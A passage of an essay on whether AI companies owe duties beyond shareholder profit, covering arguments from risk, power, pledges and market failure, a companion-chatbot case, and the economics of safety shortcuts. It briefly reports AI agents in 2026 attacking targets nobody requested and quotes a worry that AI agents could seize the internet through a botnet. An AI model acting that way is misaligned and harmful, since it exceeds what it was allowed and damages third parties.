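3. So these companies owe those people care and a justification, and a higher profit for someone else is not enough of one.

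The model that helps people plan cyberattacks fits the second premise. The hospital's patients never agreed to the model's release and may never have heard of the company. They may also get nothing in return for the risk, whereas most of the strangers whom drivers endanger also drive or take the bus, and everyone gains from roads. The company could say that the criminal does the harm, which is mostly true, but its own safety team warned that the model would help him.

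Strine (2025) points out in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* that investors in harmful products have often made a profit from companies that never compensated for the damage. Strine therefore dismisses as nonsense the theory that shareholders profit only after the company has satisfied everyone else with a legitimate claim on it.

His remedy is strict liability, at least at first. A company would pay for the harm its AI caused whether or not anyone could prove carelessness. Later, the law might allow a defence for companies with reliable evidence that their system was safer than human judgment alone. A company's failure to understand how its AI works would count against it. If the company could not pay in full, its individual investors would have to cover the rest. That would restore the incentive that bankruptcy removes, but it is drastic, because investors normally risk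 only what they put in.

The hardest objection to the argument from risk is that caution can also lead to deaths. Suppose releasing the flawed model on Monday would lead to attacks that kill 20 patients, but would also let doctors save 200 people over the next three months. If a duty to prevent harm is also a duty to do good, the company should apparently release it.

In ordinary morality, the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. A company that hasn't yet launched a useful product has not injured the people it might have helped, and few people would let a surgeon kill one patient to save ten. But the benefits do count towards the justification in the first premise. A patient might accept some risk of an attack if the same model made her own treatment much safer, so a release on Monday isn't obviously wrong with these numbers. The argument does rule out the company's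 revenue as a reason the patients should accept, but it doesn't create a duty to build helpful products.

A duty to prevent harm can be hard to distinguish from a duty to do good. In *Confronting AI's Ethical Mirror Test*, Strine notes that a single five-gigawatt data centre campus would need as much electricity as more than four million American households. He wants AI companies to pay for using only sustainable energy, which is a duty to avoid harm. He also wants them to help everyone else switch to sustainable energy faster. That sounds like a duty to do good, although part of his reason is that AI's demand for clean power could leave other people burning coal for longer.

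### Power that the public did not grant

Employees accept a manager's authority in return for pay and can resign, but the public has made no such agreement with the people who run AI companies.

1. People who make decisions of great public consequence, and whom the public cannot remove, owe the public an account of those decisions.
2. The leaders of large AI companies make decisions of this kind.
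3. So they owe the public an account, even if giving one costs their shareholders money.

An account here means reasons, the facts outsiders need to judge those reasons, and answers to critics. The duty covers more than dangerous products. If hundreds of millions of people ask a chatbot about vaccines or elections, the company's choices about how the chatbot answers matter to the public even if nobody can identify an injury.

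Strine writes that power without accountability "works only for the few with the power". He observes that most worries about AI concern workers, targets of deepfake fraud, and groups that already face discrimination, rather than the shareholders of AI companies. He would therefore make large private companies report on their treatment of workers, consumers and the environment as listed companies do, because an injury harms a worker just as much when the employer is unlisted.

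But it is unclear which public should get the account and who speaks for it. A company in California may have users in every country. Members of the public also have conflicting interests, such as a programmer whose job disappears and a small business that gets cheaper software. Charities, unions and governments all claim to represent people who never chose them. A company that picks its own critics will probably pick friendly ones, much as Bebchuk and Tallarita warned that directors would pick which stakeholders to favour.

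This is a serious difficulty for any proposal to give "the public" a vote or a veto, but it matters less for disclosure. A company can publish its safety tests without deciding who the public is, because the programmer, the business owner and a journalist in Nairobi can all read them. Details of a security flaw would have to go to a government regulator instead. Voters at least choose the government that appoints the regulator, though users abroad do not. The argument from power therefore supports a duty to explain and disclose more firmly than a duty to obey the public.

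### The pledge to benefit humanity

The main AI companies have gone further than most businesses in saying whom they serve. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a study published by the AI Now Institute, quotes three statements as they stood in October 2025. The OpenAI Charter, a public statement of the company's principles, includes the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Google DeepMind's mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity".

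1. A person or company that makes a serious promise, and gains because others rely on it, must keep it even when that becomes expensive.
2. AI companies won staff, money and trust partly by pledging to benefit humanity.
3. So they must honour the pledge even when it costs their shareholders money.

The second premise is plausible but hard to measure, because a researcher who joined for the mission probably wanted the salary too. OpenAI is the clearest case. As Lévesque shows, its 2016 application for tax-exempt status said its goal was to benefit humanity, so the pledge was part of a request for a public subsidy. The argument is weaker for Google DeepMind, because its parent company's shareholders never agreed to put a public mission alongside profit.

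Lévesque argues that all three companies accept that AI matters too much to leave to purely corporate incentives, but that all three end up settling conflicts in favour of financial interest. If that is right, they have broken their word, though Jensen's point about vague aims explains why critics would struggle to prove it in a particular case.

Friedman's worry about unelected executives acting as civil servants applies especially to a promise to benefit humanity, because the people who make it have appointed themselves to decide what counts as a benefit. A neighbour who sincerely promises to improve your house doesn't gain the right to knock down your walls. Humanity never accepted these companies' promise and has no way to release them from it or correct their interpretation of it.

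Part of the answer is that executives have to decide either way. Releasing the flawed model on Monday imposes their judgment on hospital patients just as much as a delay imposes it on customers. The pledge is also much easier to defend as a limit on what the company will do for money than as a grant of authority. Any business may hold back a product, but no mission statement can entitle a company to evade a law or try to steer an election because it believes humanity would benefit.

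### Profits from markets that fail

*An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, a 2007 article by the philosopher Joseph Heath, starts from a position close to Friedman's. Heath thinks managers have a special duty of loyalty to shareholders and needn't aim at the public good. But he argues that the reason society lets companies compete for profit also limits how they may pursue it.

1. Society permits companies to pursue profit because competition in a working market leads to an efficient use of resources.
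2. When a market fails, a company can profit in ways that defeat that purpose.
3. So it is wrong for a company to profit by exploiting a market failure, even when the law allows it.

Competition needs a justification because it permits conduct that would be unkind elsewhere. When a petrol station cuts its prices, the station across the road has to follow, and both earn less. Both would do better by agreeing to keep prices high. Society forbids that agreement because drivers gain from cheaper petrol, and because people can judge from competitive prices how scarce things are. Heath compares this to sport, where athletes might all prefer to train less but spectators benefit from their rivalry. Steroids create the same pressure to keep up, but they seriously harm athletes' health.

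Businesses can gain an unfair advantage by harmful means. In Hungary in 1994, paprika manufacturers ground old paint, much of it containing lead, into their paprika to improve its colour. Buyers couldn't tell, so honest producers were at a disadvantage, and the practice spread until officials had to remove all the country's paprika from the shops. Economists call this kind of market failure an information asymmetry, in which one side of a sale knows something important that the other does not. Externalities and monopoly power are two other kinds.

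Heath derives five rules for managers. They should not exploit market failures, break regulations that are cheap to break, or hunt for loopholes. They should keep to these rules even when rivals don't, and they should not oppose new laws that would correct a market failure. This last rule covers lobbying, where Friedman's doctrine has a gap. Heath thinks the petroleum industry's fight against a ban on leaded petrol was doubly wrong, because companies profited from the harm and then spent money to remain free to cause it.

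He developed the theory further in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, a collection of 13 essays, and applied it to corporate governance and shareholder primacy in *Ethics for Capitalists* (2023). In a boardroom, the theory has an advantage over the other three arguments because it uses the same reason that defenders of shareholder value give. *The Corporation's Place in Society* (Rauterberg, 2016), a review of the essays, points out that, according to a leading treatise on company law, there is little to recommend a system in which workers or creditors lose $2 for every $1 that shareholders gain. The treatise's case for favouring shareholders is that doing so usually serves everyone.

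Rauterberg accepts most of this but doubts that a company could follow it. He imagines ExxonMobil's managers deciding to charge for the climate damage their fuel causes, estimated at $85 per ton of carbon dioxide. The share price would plummet, and the shareholders or a new owner would soon replace the managers. Heath concedes that competitive pressure would probably stop any company from following all five rules in the near term. He argues that such pressure can excuse wrongdoing but not justify it, so a manager who cheats because every rival cheats has still done wrong but deserves less blame.

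The rules also miss some serious harms. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (Endörfer and Larue, 2022) describes a grower of red apples who has no savings. A rival introduces blue apples, red ones go out of fashion, and she starves. She was ruined by a change in prices, which is a normal part of a working market, and nobody lied to her, polluted her land or formed a monopoly. The same would be true of translators who lose their living to a cheaper and equally good AI system. Under Heath's argument, their complaint has no weight against the AI company, although he could support taxes and benefits to help them.

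Endörfer and Larue argue that Heath's view faces a dilemma in real markets. Requiring managers to act as they would under perfect competition demands information that nobody has, but requiring only that their deals benefit both sides sets the standard too low. They would instead forbid managers to discriminate or to exploit market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm. That narrower rule seems better suited to AI companies, because a board can understand a memo from its safety team without a model of the perfect economy.

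### Freeman's stakeholders and the problem of vague duties

Business ethicists more often use stakeholder theory, which R. Edward Freeman set out in his 1984 book *Strategic Management*. Freeman defines a stakeholder as any group or person who can affect a company's success or is affected by its activities. He presented the theory as practical advice for managers, who should look for decisions that serve customers, workers, suppliers, communities and investors together. In the moral version, now standard in the field, managers owe each group consideration for its own sake and must balance the groups' interests when they conflict.

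The theory draws on the arguments from risk and power but extends the duty to everyone the company affects. That makes it hard to apply to the unreleased model, because customers want the model on Monday, hospitals want it delayed, and employees disagree with one another. Heath adds that a manager can't be a loyal agent of every group at once. A buyer negotiating with a supplier owes the supplier honesty, but can't also owe it the highest possible price.

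There is some evidence that companies with many goals perform badly. Rauterberg reports Heath's survey of the state-owned companies that many rich countries ran in the mid-twentieth century, which had to make a profit and meet social responsibilities. They often failed at both, and they used their position inside the government to resist regulation. These companies answered to politicians, however, so state ownership may explain their failures as much as having many goals does.

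Jensen's objection to multiple goals is much weaker against limits on how managers pursue profit. A rule such as "Do not sell this while hiding what we know about its dangers" is clear enough to follow, and it leaves profit as the manager's single goal. Heath notes that managers are usually best placed to know whether a plan makes money by lowering costs or by shifting them onto others.

### What Strine would have boards do

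Strine tries to make the broader duty something boards can act on. He would prefer binding regulation, but turns to company governance partly because he thinks the US government has lost interest in regulating. He wants the law to state that directors "shall" serve workers, consumers, communities, the environment and society as well as shareholders. Delaware's public benefit corporation comes close to this, but he recognises that shareholders still hold most of the power to choose its directors. He therefore suggests letting employees elect part of the board, or at least creating a board committee responsible for fair pay and safe working conditions.

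Most of his other proposals aim to ensure that directors know what the company is doing. Strine recalls the board of Enron, the energy trader that collapsed in 2001. Enron claimed to have protected itself against a fall in its own share price, but the protection came from separate entities whose main asset was Enron shares, so it would fail when the company needed it. Strine thinks the directors would have seen this if they had asked someone to explain the arrangement in plain language.

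He wants directors to ask how their company uses AI to make money, and to try the system themselves. At a bank, they should see it as both the loan officer and the applicant would. A specialist committee, separate from the audit committee, should oversee the main risks of the business. Directors who can't or won't learn the technology should give up their seats, and those who stay should use AI to test their own thinking without deferring to it. Pay should not depend on sales alone, and employees should be able to raise concerns in good faith.

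Strine also wants AI companies to seek B Corp certification, a private label from the nonprofit B Lab that is separate from the legal form of a public benefit corporation. Certification would let outsiders compare companies, though he acknowledges that it has critics.

These practices would help by making it harder for a board to claim it didn't know about a harm, and several are inexpensive. They would do less to restrain a board that understands the harm and decides to accept it. The most ambitious proposal would give employees votes but would give a hospital patient only a report.

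### A product that harms one user in a thousand

Strine wants directors to ask, among other things, whether their AI tool would deepen a suicidal user's depression. Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot to 10 million adults and makes $300 million a year. Its own researchers find that one user in a thousand, or 10,000 people, becomes seriously depressed because of the product. Most of the others enjoy it, and some say it has helped them through a lonely year. The company could prevent nearly all the harm by ending very long conversations and directing distressed users to human help, but people would use the product less and profit would fall by $90 million. No law requires the company to make the change or publish its findings.

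The four arguments agree about secrecy and disagree about what else the company owes.

| Argument | Keep the findings secret | Publish them and change nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Wrong | Wrong if the change is a reasonable precaution |
| Power | Wrong | Acceptable if the company also answers its critics |
| Promise | Wrong, for a company that made the pledge | Unclear |
| Markets | Wrong | Acceptable if users understand the danger and the company pays for harm to others |

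The change would cost about $9,000 for each person it protects. That seems a reasonable price for preventing serious depression, so the argument from risk supports the change. The company can reply that adults who have read a clear warning consent to the danger, as mountaineers do. This reply is good for most of its customers, but it is weak for someone already in crisis and would fail for children.

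The argument from power helps these users less. A company that published its research, gave its reasons and debated its critics would have fully accounted for its decision, even if that decision left the users at risk.

The promise to benefit humanity gives the least stable answer. It binds only the companies that made it, so two firms could sell the same chatbot to the same people and only one would be at fault. Even that firm could defend itself by pointing to the millions of people who like the product. Its critics could point to the word "responsibly", which appears in both Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's statements, or ask whether a company with this mission should assign engineers to companion chatbots at all.

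On Heath's view, the company does wrong by selling to people who don't know what it knows, and by leaving families and public hospitals with the costs. Once it has fixed both problems, it may keep its $300 million, less whatever it pays for those costs, even if some informed users still come to harm. But his argument assumes that buyers know what they want, which doesn't fit a user who can't stop talking to the chatbot at night and regrets it every morning very well. Endörfer and Larue's version would be stricter wherever the company profits from a failure of this kind, because the harm is serious and foreseeable.

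Under Strine's strict liability, the company would owe $200 million a year if courts awarded the 10,000 users an average of $20,000 each. A board that cared only about profit would then spend the $90 million.

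## The "penny wise and pound foolish" argument, step by step

A board doesn't need a sense of duty to the public to spend $90 million avoiding a $200 million bill. If cutting corners usually cost AI companies more than it saved them, the dispute between Friedman and his critics would matter much less, because a greedy leader and a conscientious one would make the same choices.

The proverb "penny wise and pound foolish" describes people who are careful with small sums and careless with large ones, such as a homeowner who puts off a $200 roof repair and later pays $20,000 for new ceilings. Similarly, a company that releases its flawed model on Monday gains three months of sales but risks losing much more to lawsuits, departing customers and staff, and harsh regulation. In the worst case, a disaster could destroy the company. So even a chief executive who cares only about the company should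 wait. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, the technology investor Geoff Ralston makes the related claim that safety and security don't have to come at the expense of profit.

The *Financial Times* reported a possible shortcut of this kind in April 2025, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. It reported that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate the company's latest models, down from several months, and that the tests had become less thorough (quoted in Goldbach, 2025).

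Cutting safety work saves little money. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated AI companies' staffing and concluded that investment in safety roles looked like a "rounding error" beside the money spent making models more powerful. The time saved can be worth much more. In November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that he called this delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

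By a rough calculation, delaying a new model for six weeks could cost a company of Anthropic's size about $1 billion. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, a $2 trillion valuation would be about 31 times Anthropic's annualised revenue in July 2026. That implies revenue of about $65 billion a year, or more than $7 billion in six weeks. The company would keep selling its older models during the delay, so the estimate assumes it would lose only a seventh of its sales.

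### Whose long run

Baldwin and Loukides (2024), in *Corporate Responsibility in the Age of AI*, write that when companies care only about short-term shareholder value, "everybody loses", including the stockholders. That runs together three claims, which can come apart:

- The company loses, because the shortcut eventually costs it more than it gained.
- Investors who own many companies lose, because the shortcut damages their other holdings, even if the company that took it comes out ahead.
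- Society loses, once the count includes people such as hospital patients, whose injuries may not reduce the value of anyone's shares.

Only the claim about the company gives a purely self-interested leader a reason to wait, but the most alarming warnings tend to be about society. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands how serious the stakes are. A reader could agree with him and still expect the race to be profitable.

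In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives evidence both for and against the view that restraint pays. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that other companies then took more interest in that practice, and that customers sometimes respond in a similar way. But he also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, which suggests that restraint doesn't always pay for itself.

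Outsiders disagree about how much AI companies sacrifice by being cautious. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that calls to slow down may be sincere but points out that slowing down would also help the leading companies strategically. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic's filing for its public share offering played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Morningstar advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models.

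### When a shortcut pays

A shortcut that brings a small gain now and risks a large loss later isn't necessarily foolish, because the loss may be very unlikely. For example, it isn't worth spending $200 on a repair to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of paying $20,000 for new ceilings. To complete the argument, one has to multiply the loss by its probability.

Suppose a shortcut brings the company a gain *G* and adds *p* to the probability of a disaster. It pays the company if

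*G* > *p* × the company's own loss.

It is good for society only if

*G* + any benefit to others > *p* × everyone's loss.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion could gain $1 billion from a shortcut that adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster. The disaster would wipe out the company and do $10 trillion of harm in total. Assume for now that nobody else benefits from the shortcut. The company's expected loss is 0.1 per cent of $100 billion, or $0.1 billion, so it comes out $0.9 billion ahead. Society's expected loss is $10 billion, ten times the gain. Taking the shortcut would therefore be wrong, even though the chief executive would not be pound foolish on the company's behalf.

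With these figures, the company profits from any shortcut that adds less than 1 per cent to the chance of disaster. Society benefits only if the added chance is below 0.01 per cent. Between those two limits, a company acting in its own interest would take a shortcut that harms everyone else. The range is wide because the total harm is 100 times the company's worth.

The comparison may overstate the shortcut's benefit to society. If the $1 billion comes from customers who would otherwise have bought a similar product from a rival, much of it is a transfer between companies and society gains little. But a model that helps doctors or programmers may bring large benefits that the company can't charge for. In this example, those benefits would have to exceed $9 billion to justify the risk.

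With some other numbers, even a selfish leader should refuse. In the last three cases below, the company expects to lose more than it gains, so the proverb applies.

| Case | Gain | Added chance of disaster | Company's worth | Company expects to lose | Society expects to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $1 billion | 0.1% | $100 billion | $0.1 billion | $10 billion |
| More dangerous shortcut | $1 billion | 2% | $100 billion | $2 billion | $200 billion |
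| Smaller gain | $0.05 billion | 0.1% | $100 billion | $0.1 billion | $10 billion |
| More valuable company | $1 billion | 0.1% | $2 trillion | $2 billion | $10 billion |

The last case is close to a real one. Morningstar valued Anthropic at $965 billion before its shares were listed, and said the company was reportedly aiming for $2 trillion. At $965 billion, a 0.1 per cent chance of ruin costs the owners an expected $965 million, almost exactly what the shortcut brings in. Owners of a company that size have much more reason to be careful than owners of a start-up, but society's expected loss is still about ten times theirs.

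A company can also be too cautious. Suppose it would gain only $0.05 billion from releasing the model because it plans to give it away to medical researchers, whose work with it would be worth $20 billion to patients. The company would decide against the release because its expected loss of $0.1 billion is larger than its gain. Society would gain $20.05 billion and expect to lose $10 billion, so on this measure the release would be worthwhile.

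The calculation depends on *p*, which nobody can measure accurately when it is so small. If the chief executive thinks the added risk is 0.1 per cent and the safety team thinks it is 2 per cent, they disagree about whether the release is even profitable, and the chief executive has a motive to prefer the lower figure. Experience does little to settle the disagreement. If a company takes a 0.1 per cent risk 100 times, there is about a 90 per cent chance that nothing goes wrong, and its managers could easily conclude that the warnings were exaggerated. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the *Financial Times* reported on its shorter tests and is worth close to $1 trillion now, but one would expect that whether the risk was zero or 2 per cent.

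### Losses that fall on someone else

The original example assumes the disaster would cost the company everything it has. Limited liability still caps the owners' loss at $100 billion, since shareholders don't owe a bankrupt company's remaining debts. The company loses the same amount whether it does $200 billion of harm or $10 trillion, so it has no financial reason to spend money making the worst disasters less severe.

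Anthropic's IPO filing includes a risk of this size. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". For investors, this is a warning that their shares could become worthless. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. In terms of the formula, the filing describes the company's own loss at length but includes very little about the total loss.

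Discounting shrinks the company's loss further. Investors value a future loss at less than the same loss today, because money can earn a return in the meantime. At 10 per cent a year, $15 billion grows to about $100 billion in 20 years, so a $100 billion loss 20 years away counts as only $15 billion now. The company should refuse the shortcut with a 2 per cent risk if the disaster would come at once. But if the disaster would come in 20 years, the expected loss falls from $2 billion to $0.3 billion, and the shortcut is profitable, as it is whenever the disaster is more than about seven years away. Discounting makes sense for money but is much harder to defend for deaths, since a patient who dies in 2046 loses as much as one who dies today.

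Executives can also leave before the loss occurs. A chief executive might receive a bonus for an early release, sell her shares after three years and retire. She would then have little money at stake in a disaster in the fifth year. Her reputation might suffer, but the remaining shareholders would bear the financial loss.

Discounting and executives' early departures matter less if the danger is close. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Discounting at 10 per cent reduces a loss one year away by only about 9 per cent, and most of today's executives would still be in their jobs. But the legal bills could come much later, because courts might need years to decide who was responsible.

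A small company may have the most to gain from a shortcut. Suppose a start-up worth $2 billion has a flawed model and is running out of cash. If it waits three months, it has a 50 per cent chance of going bankrupt. If it releases the model now, it will survive unless a disaster destroys it. Waiting leaves the owners with an expected $1 billion, so releasing is better for them as long as the chance of a disaster is below 50 per cent. Careful managers would face the same incentive, because long-term benefits are worth very little to a company that may soon go bankrupt.

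The largest companies can't make the same excuse so easily. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand, so it could survive a three-month delay, or several. But he also estimates that it has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, so it still needs its sales to grow quickly.

### Why rational managers sacrifice the future

The stock market can fail to deter shortcuts that reduce a company's long-run value, as the economist Jeremy Stein showed in a 1989 article, *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*. In his model, managers sacrifice the future even though investors are rational and know that managers are doing it. This is surprising because investors who understand the long-run harm should mark down the company's shares, which should discourage a manager who cares about the share price.

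The model assumes that managers care about today's share price as well as the company's long-run value, perhaps because they will soon sell shares or because a low price would invite a takeover. It also assumes that investors can see a company's reported profit but not everything the managers did to produce it. Because good years are often followed by more good years, investors value a company more highly when its profit rises.

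Suppose a company has an underlying profit of $100 million. Its manager can add $10 million to this year's profit by skipping maintenance, but this will cost the company $20 million next year, for a net loss of $10 million. Investors value the company at ten times their estimate of its underlying profit, and subtract $20 million if they expect a hidden bill next year.

| What investors expect | What the manager does | Reported profit | Investors' estimate of underlying profit | Value of the company |
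|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | Maintains the equipment | $100 million | $100 million | $1,000 million |
| No shortcut | Skips maintenance | $110 million | $110 million | $1,100 million |
| A shortcut | Skips maintenance | $110 million | $100 million | $980 million |
| A shortcut | Maintains the equipment | $100 million | $90 million | $880 million |

If investors trust the manager, skipping maintenance adds $100 million to the company's value until they find out. Investors know this, so they assume that every company has inflated its profit by $10 million and adjust for it. If an honest manager reports $100 million, they conclude that the company really earned only $90 million. Honesty would cut the company's value from $980 million to $880 million, so this manager skips maintenance too. Investors aren't fooled, but shareholders are still worse off than they would be if everyone were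 honest. Stein compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

The same could happen with safety testing. Investors can see an AI company's revenue and release dates more easily than how thoroughly it tests its models. If they assume every company rushes its tests, a company that spends an extra three months testing looks like one whose research has stalled. Its chief executive could explain the delay, but a company with stalled research would offer the same explanation.

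Amodei wants every leading AI company to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. His aim is public safety, but published findings could also let investors tell a careful company from a slow one. That would reduce the manager's incentive to cheat, which in Stein's model exists only because investors can't see the shortcut.

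Stein's result is about damage to a company's own shareholders. Even if that problem were solved, managers who faithfully served the company's long-term interests would still accept the $1 billion shortcut that exposes society to a $10 billion expected loss.

### Making the company pay for more of the harm

Laws and contracts can bring the company's answer closer to society's, most simply through liability. Suppose a shortcut gains $1 billion and adds a 3 per cent chance of $50 billion in harm. If the victims can't win in court and the company would lose only $5 billion of business, its expected loss is $0.15 billion, so it takes the shortcut. If courts would make it pay for all the harm, it expects to pay $1.5 billion in compensation, so it refuses. Liability works well here because the company is worth $100 billion and could afford the damages. On paper, the largest AI companies might even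 be able to pay for the damage from the kind of botnet attack that worries Amodei, but their market value would fall sharply as soon as they seemed likely to owe the money.

Liability can't correct the incentive in the original example, because that company already stands to lose everything. For the expected loss to match the $1 billion gain, someone with a say in the decision would have to bear at least $1 trillion of the $10 trillion harm. Strine's proposal to make individual investors cover what the company can't pay would move in that direction, but few people would buy shares on those terms.

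Compulsory insurance is less drastic. An insurer charging a fair price would ask $0.9 billion to cover an extra 0.1 per cent chance of a $900 billion claim. That premium and the $0.1 billion expected loss of the company itself would cancel the gain. The company would also pay the premium now, so neither discounting nor an executive's plan to retire would reduce it. The insurer would have good reason to inspect the safety tests before setting the price. The difficulty is the size of the policy, because an insurer can go bankrupt too if its assets don't cover a $900 billion claim.

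Courts or regulators could also charge extra for small accidents that might easily have been much worse. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei notes that the economic damage was minimal but thinks a more capable group of agents with similar misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. Suppose a shortcut brings a 20 per cent chance of a minor incident along with its 0.1 per cent chance of disaster. If each minor incident drew a charge of $50 billion, the company's expected payment would be $10 billion, which equals the full expected harm to society. But that charge is half of the company's value, and few judges would impose it for an accident that hurt nobody.

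Deferred pay leaves executives exposed to later losses even if they leave early. Suppose a chief executive will get a $5 million bonus for releasing a model on time, and the company makes her hold $200 million of its shares for ten years, even if she resigns. If the release has a 3 per cent chance of making those shares worthless, her expected loss is $6 million, which is more than the bonus, so she should turn the bonus down. In Stein's model, a long holding period also makes managers care less about today's share price.

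But at a risk of 0.1 per cent, she expects to lose only $200,000 and should take the bonus. Deferred pay makes an executive think like a patient shareholder, who would want the shortcut in the original example.

### Distant benefits as an excuse

Thinking about the long run can also lead a company to treat people badly now. The formula counts benefits to others, and a leader who expects AI to transform the world can assign them an enormous value. Suppose he believes that releasing the model on Monday adds a 0.01 per cent chance of a transformation worth $1,000 trillion. The expected benefit is $100 billion, ten times the expected harm of $10 billion, so releasing the model looks like a duty. Nobody can check the probability or the value he chose, and he could use the same calculation to excuse almost anything.

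In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport blames present harms from AI on reckless experiments by companies pursuing superintelligence. He thinks they could avoid those harms by concentrating on useful products and following ordinary safety procedures. One can agree with him about the recklessness without believing that superintelligence is a fairy tale. In fact, leaders who have good reason to expect very powerful AI are more tempted to use its pursuit as an excuse for recklessness.

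Fear of a distant disaster can have a similar effect. A company could assign its whole safety staff to preventing human extinction and leave nobody to work on a chatbot that makes one user in a thousand seriously depressed. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) takes both short-term and long-term risks seriously, but argues that extreme predictions, hopeful or gloomy, weaken efforts to govern AI, and that it is better to concentrate on holding people accountable for the technology.

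The distant benefits may be real, and delaying them also harms people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, but he still wants companies to slow down.

A fair calculation would count only the difference the shortcut makes. Waiting three months delays any cures the model might help find, and some people will die in that time, but it doesn't cancel the cures. The same standard of evidence should also apply to hopes and fears. A leader who dismisses a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster as speculation can't then rely on a 0.01 per cent chance of a transformed world.

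Even an accurate total doesn't show who is harmed and who benefits. The chatbot's depressed users may not be the people a future medicine would cure, and the company could protect those users for $90 million a year without giving up its medical research.

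## Evidence on what short-term choices cost companies

Whether shortcuts cost companies more than they save is largely a question of fact. Frontier AI companies are too few and too young to provide enough evidence to settle it, but economists have spent decades studying how ordinary companies trade future profits for present ones. They have found good evidence that managers do this, but disagree about how much it costs, who is to blame and whether protecting managers from investors would help.

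### What finance chiefs admit

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed finance executives at 401 companies. Their main results come from about 300 listed companies. Of these executives, 80 per cent said their company would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance if it were about to miss its profit target, and 55 per cent said it would delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value. Only 8 per cent said it would change accounting assumptions, which would improve reported profit without changing the business itself.

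The survey also described a project that would earn 16 per cent a year for a company whose capital costs 12 per cent. The project is worth doing, but it would lower this quarter's profit by 10 cents a share. Stock analysts expect $1.90 a share.

| Profit per share without the project | Profit per share with it | Average chance the company would invest |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
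| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is equally good in every row, but its chances drop by 21 percentage points when it would push the company from meeting the forecast to missing it.

Survey answers may not match what executives actually do. Only about a tenth of the executives replied, and some may have repeated what they had learned at business school. But few people readily admit to damaging their own company, so Graham and colleagues suspect that the true figures are higher. Most of the executives thought they were choosing the lesser evil, because investors react so badly when a company misses its forecast by even a cent or two. They were in much the same position as the managers in Stein's model, who sacrifice long-term value even though investors know they are doing it.

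Of the technology companies in the sample, 72 per cent would delay a project to meet a target, compared with 53 per cent of the other companies, though the technology group was small.

### Listed and private companies

If stock market pressure causes the problem, private companies should suffer less from it because they have no share price to protect. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) tested this by comparing listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry. Its data on private companies covered more than 400,000 firm-years (one firm-year is one company for one year) between 2001 and 2011.

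The private companies invested substantially more, even though a stock market listing gives a company access to cheaper capital. Their investment also responded about four times as strongly to changes in investment opportunities.

To test whether managers of listed companies might just be lazier, since scattered shareholders watch them less closely, Asker and colleagues looked at how strongly share prices react to news about profits. Where prices hardly react, managers gain little by inflating this quarter's figures, and there the listed companies adjusted their investment as readily as the private ones. Where prices reacted more strongly, the listed companies adjusted it less readily while the private ones behaved the same, a pattern that laziness would not easily explain.

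This is good evidence that pressure on the share price distorts investment. It is weaker evidence of how much that costs companies, because a company that invests more doesn't necessarily invest more wisely. Owners also choose whether to list their company, so listed and private companies may differ in ways the data don't show. Asker and colleagues tried to address this with several checks, including following companies that changed status.

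Their comparison also assumes that private companies face less short-term pressure. Lenders and venture capitalists have targets too, however, and the finance chiefs' survey gives some reason to doubt the assumption. Among the 46 private companies it included, 86 per cent of executives would cut discretionary spending to reach a profit target, slightly more than at the listed companies. That group is too small to overturn the larger study, but it suggests that an AI company doesn't escape the temptation by staying private.

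### A near-random test of longer-term pay

The ideal experiment would randomly make some companies focus more on the long term. Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, came fairly close by using shareholder votes. They collected 808 proposals from 1997 to 2012 that urged companies to tie executives' pay to long-term results, for instance by giving executives shares they could not sell right away.

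A company where such a proposal wins 50.1 per cent of the vote, as one did at the telecoms manufacturer Lucent in 2005, should be much like one where it wins 49.9 per cent. If the two companies later diverge, the vote is probably the reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

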